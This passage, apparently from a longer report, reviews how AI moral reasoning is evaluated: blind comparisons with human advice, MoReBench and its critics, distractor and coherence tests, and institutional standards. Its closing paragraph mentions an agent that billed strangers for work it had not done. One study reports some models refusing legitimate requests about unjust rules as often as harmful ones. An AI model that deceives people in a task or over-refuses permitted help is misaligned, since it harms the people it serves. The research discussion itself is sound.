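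Other researchers train models to predict each annotator separately. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) scores these predictions person by person, so someone who labelled twenty posts counts as much as someone who labelled two thousand. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that such models are worst at predicting the annotators who disagree most with the others, and found no significant sign that having more of a person's answers helped. So far, these methods are better at revealing that a minority exists than at representing its views. According to a survey of the field, *Beyond Consensus* (2026), separate scores for each group can reveal disparities but not which outcome would be fair.

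### Asking people to rate moral advice

Researchers have also used blind comparisons, like those for fiction, to judge moral advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. A student wrote one passage in each pair and GPT-4 wrote the other.

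The participants rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, trustworthy, fair and virtuous than the student's, but not as more compassionate. They also agreed more with GPT-4's answers, by a margin equivalent to siding with GPT-4 on six of ten pairs. After the researchers revealed that a computer had written half of the passages, 80% of the participants correctly identified the computer's passage in more than half of the pairs. GPT-4 therefore failed the version of the test that requires a machine to pass for a person, but it passed the one that requires its moral answers to be at least as good as a person's.

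This is weaker evidence of moral ability than it sounds. Many of the questions were about acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as armed robbery, so they tested how well the writer could explain a shared judgement. The human answers came from students in an introductory philosophy course, although the researchers picked the best of 68 sets of answers. GPT-4's passages were also about a quarter longer, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the participants' preference to style.

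Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with a much stronger human opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

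The word "perceived" in the title matters because the raters were members of the public, and other ethicists might have judged differently, as trained readers of fiction did. How much such a difference matters depends on the task. A grieving widow's reaction to advice is part of what makes it good, though she might feel comforted by advice that later harms her. In sentencing, the public might prefer the explanation given for an unjust sentence.

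Kilov and colleagues broke moral judgement into steps, such as picking out the relevant features of a case and weighing them. Members of the public compared answers from six models with the best of several human answers. On cases from earlier research, every model did at least as well as the people at every step. On 12 new cases, which had less loaded language and more irrelevant detail, three models were significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant features.

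The researchers report these results as log-odds, β, which convert to a win rate by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−β)). For picking out relevant features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated win rate against the human answers fell from 53% (β = 0.14) to 41% (β = −0.35). The old cases may have been in the models' training data, so the experiment can't show whether the models struggled with the irrelevant detail or with unfamiliar cases. Kilov and colleagues also tested professional philosophers on the new cases, and the judges rated their answers no higher than other people's, so either the philosophers had no special skill at these problems or the judges couldn't recognise it.

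### Scoring reasons instead of verdicts

*MoReBench* (2025) is designed to score moral reasoning without deciding who is right. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging answers to 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point. In the doctor's case, a criterion might be whether the answer considers each patient's chance of survival. Another model checks an answer against the criteria.

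To test whether the lists favoured one conclusion, the researchers had experts write good essays for opposite sides of 30 dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so a writer can apparently do equally well on either side. The experts' essays also fell far short of full marks, so it is hard to interpret a model's score of 70%.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the original comparison was unfair because the experts wrote lists of considerations while the models wrote essays. They gave models the same task as the experts and measured how much of the experts' lists the models covered.

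| Model | Essay score | Share of the experts' list covered by the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than the essay scores suggest. The bottom two rows are a reason to be more cautious. If Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, can nearly match Claude Opus 4.6 at listing considerations, the list task requires little more than general knowledge. The models' scores differ much more on the essays, which require selecting and weighing considerations. Zhu and Lazar's argument about the marking is more persuasive, because they found that 44% of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule on generality and that rewriting those criteria raised models' essay scores by an average of 18.4 points.

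### Changes that shouldn't matter

Testers don't need to know the right answer to check whether a system's answer is affected by a factor that is irrelevant on every serious moral view. Joshua May, a co-author of Haas, Bridgers and colleagues' *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), gave an example to UAB Reporter (2026). Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but can be fine when planning a surprise party, so a competent judge should take the party into account. The judge should ignore whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday, since that doesn't make it any more acceptable.

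Haas and colleagues distinguish moral *performance*, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral *competence*, which is giving them because of the relevant considerations. They want tests to use unfamiliar cases, since familiar ones probably appear in the models' training data along with commentary on them. They also want testers to vary the format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and short open-reply formats. Neither change addresses differences between cultures, so they also suggest a global effort to build culturally specific tests.

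The results on irrelevant changes so far seem to conflict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short passages before moral questions, describing things like a picnic or a foul smell. On easy questions, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages lowered one small model's probability of choosing the moral action by about 30 percentage points compared with no passage. Compared with neutral passages, unpleasant ones lowered it by at most 9 points in any model, so much of the shift may come from adding any text at all.

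Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable verdict in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then added irrelevant stories, details or chat histories and asked again. The models often listed a different number of features the second time, but the meaning of the features stayed much the same.

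Both findings may be right. Shaw and colleagues measured the choices of GPT-4.1 and several small models, whereas Kilov, Guyot and colleagues measured lists of features. A model could notice the same features each time and still weigh them differently. The second method also relies on embeddings, which can give high similarity scores to different ideas, as the research on metaphors showed. Stability is necessary for good judgement but not enough, because a system that makes the same moral error every time would pass any test of stability.

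### Does anyone outperform anyone at ethics?

Some philosophers doubt that it means anything to outperform someone at these tasks. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that claims about artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible, which philosophers dispute. This doubt is strongest where the disagreement is purely about values, as between the judge who favours deterrence and the judge who favours reform. It is much weaker if one of the judges gives longer sentences before lunch, because nobody on either side thinks lunch is relevant. If nobody can outperform anybody at a task, then AI can't fall short of people at it either, and a definition of AGI that includes the task can't be tested on that part.

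The philosopher Seth Lazar, a co-author of both Kilov studies, thinks that much can be scored without agreed answers. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar asks whether a system's judgements are reasonable, meaning well argued and within a socially acceptable range, and whether they are coherent with one another. One of Lazar's studies tested coherence with "ladders" of seven statements, each clearly better than the last. For example, a ladder might run from saving one life to saving seven. A model choosing between each step and a fixed alternative, such as restoring a famous painting, should choose saving lives more often as the number of lives rises. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on coherence, compared with 10% for a model trained only to predict text.

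Coherence is a useful test for sentencing, where people in similar situations should get similar sentences. But a fanatic's views can be perfectly coherent, so Lazar excludes fanatics by requiring views to be socially acceptable. This brings back the question of whose society decides which views are acceptable. Lazar also accepts that some reasonable views, such as a libertarianism based on selfish non-interference, are unpleasant.

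Testers can also score how well a system responds to objections, even when they don't agree on the right answer. MoReBench doesn't test this because it scores single answers. If a system recommends removing an insulting post, for example, testers could add the relevant fact that the writer was quoting the insult to criticise it, or they could merely insist that the system is wrong. A system that changes its verdict 80% of the time after the new fact but 10% of the time after mere insistence is responding to reasons, while one that changes it 80% of the time after either is giving in to pressure.

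A third approach is to let legitimate institutions set the standard. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* treats moral disagreement as a problem of political legitimacy as well as justification. It describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from one medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The program couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so somebody had to choose between them. A hospital board or a legislature has at least some authority to make such a decision. In practice, AI companies make many of these decisions themselves. *Governing AI through character* observes that Anthropic's judgements often enter through the principles, prompts, labels and thresholds it chooses.

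This approach works well for allocating treatment and for moderation, where published rules often exist. The rules would be standing instructions in the harness, so the same model could serve two hospitals with different priorities. A good score would then show that the system applies the rules well, but not that the rules are good or that the system can recognise a bad one. Lazar describes an experiment in which models received requests for help in getting round unjust or absurd rules, along with requests that deserved refusal. OpenAI's models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. No institution has the authority to say what the widow should have done, although a professional body can require a counsellor to notice signs that a client is at risk of suicide.

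### Value-laden claims that can be refuted

"AI makes better moral decisions than people" can't be tested until the speaker chooses a standard. Narrower claims about all four examples can be.

| Task | Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing advice | The defendant's ethnic group makes no difference to the system's advice | A consistent gap between pairs of cases that differ only in names suggesting ethnicity |
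| Scarce treatment | It applies the hospital's published rules at least as accurately as the hospital's doctors | More errors than the doctors make, on cases where the rules give a definite answer |
| Moderation | It predicts how opinion splits within each affected group, to within five points | A larger error for any group |
| Grief counselling | Its clients recover at least as well as those of trained counsellors | Worse recovery after six months, with clients assigned at random |

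The moderation claim requires the system to predict the whole split, so a system can't meet it by always predicting the majority view. The grief claim still depends on a value judgement about what counts as recovery, but the researchers can agree on a measure before they start.

Most of the experiments above test what a model says about a case, which may differ from what an agent does during a long task. Lazar separates the ability to recognise reasons from the disposition to act on them. Qwen 3.8, the agent that billed strangers for work it hadn't done, might well have condemned such invoices if asked about them. Testers could give a system each dilemma twice, once as a question and once as a situation halfway through a job with a deadline. If a system advises against overriding a patient's refusal but books the operation when doing the job, its good advice isn't evidence that it can be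 trusted to run a hospital ward.
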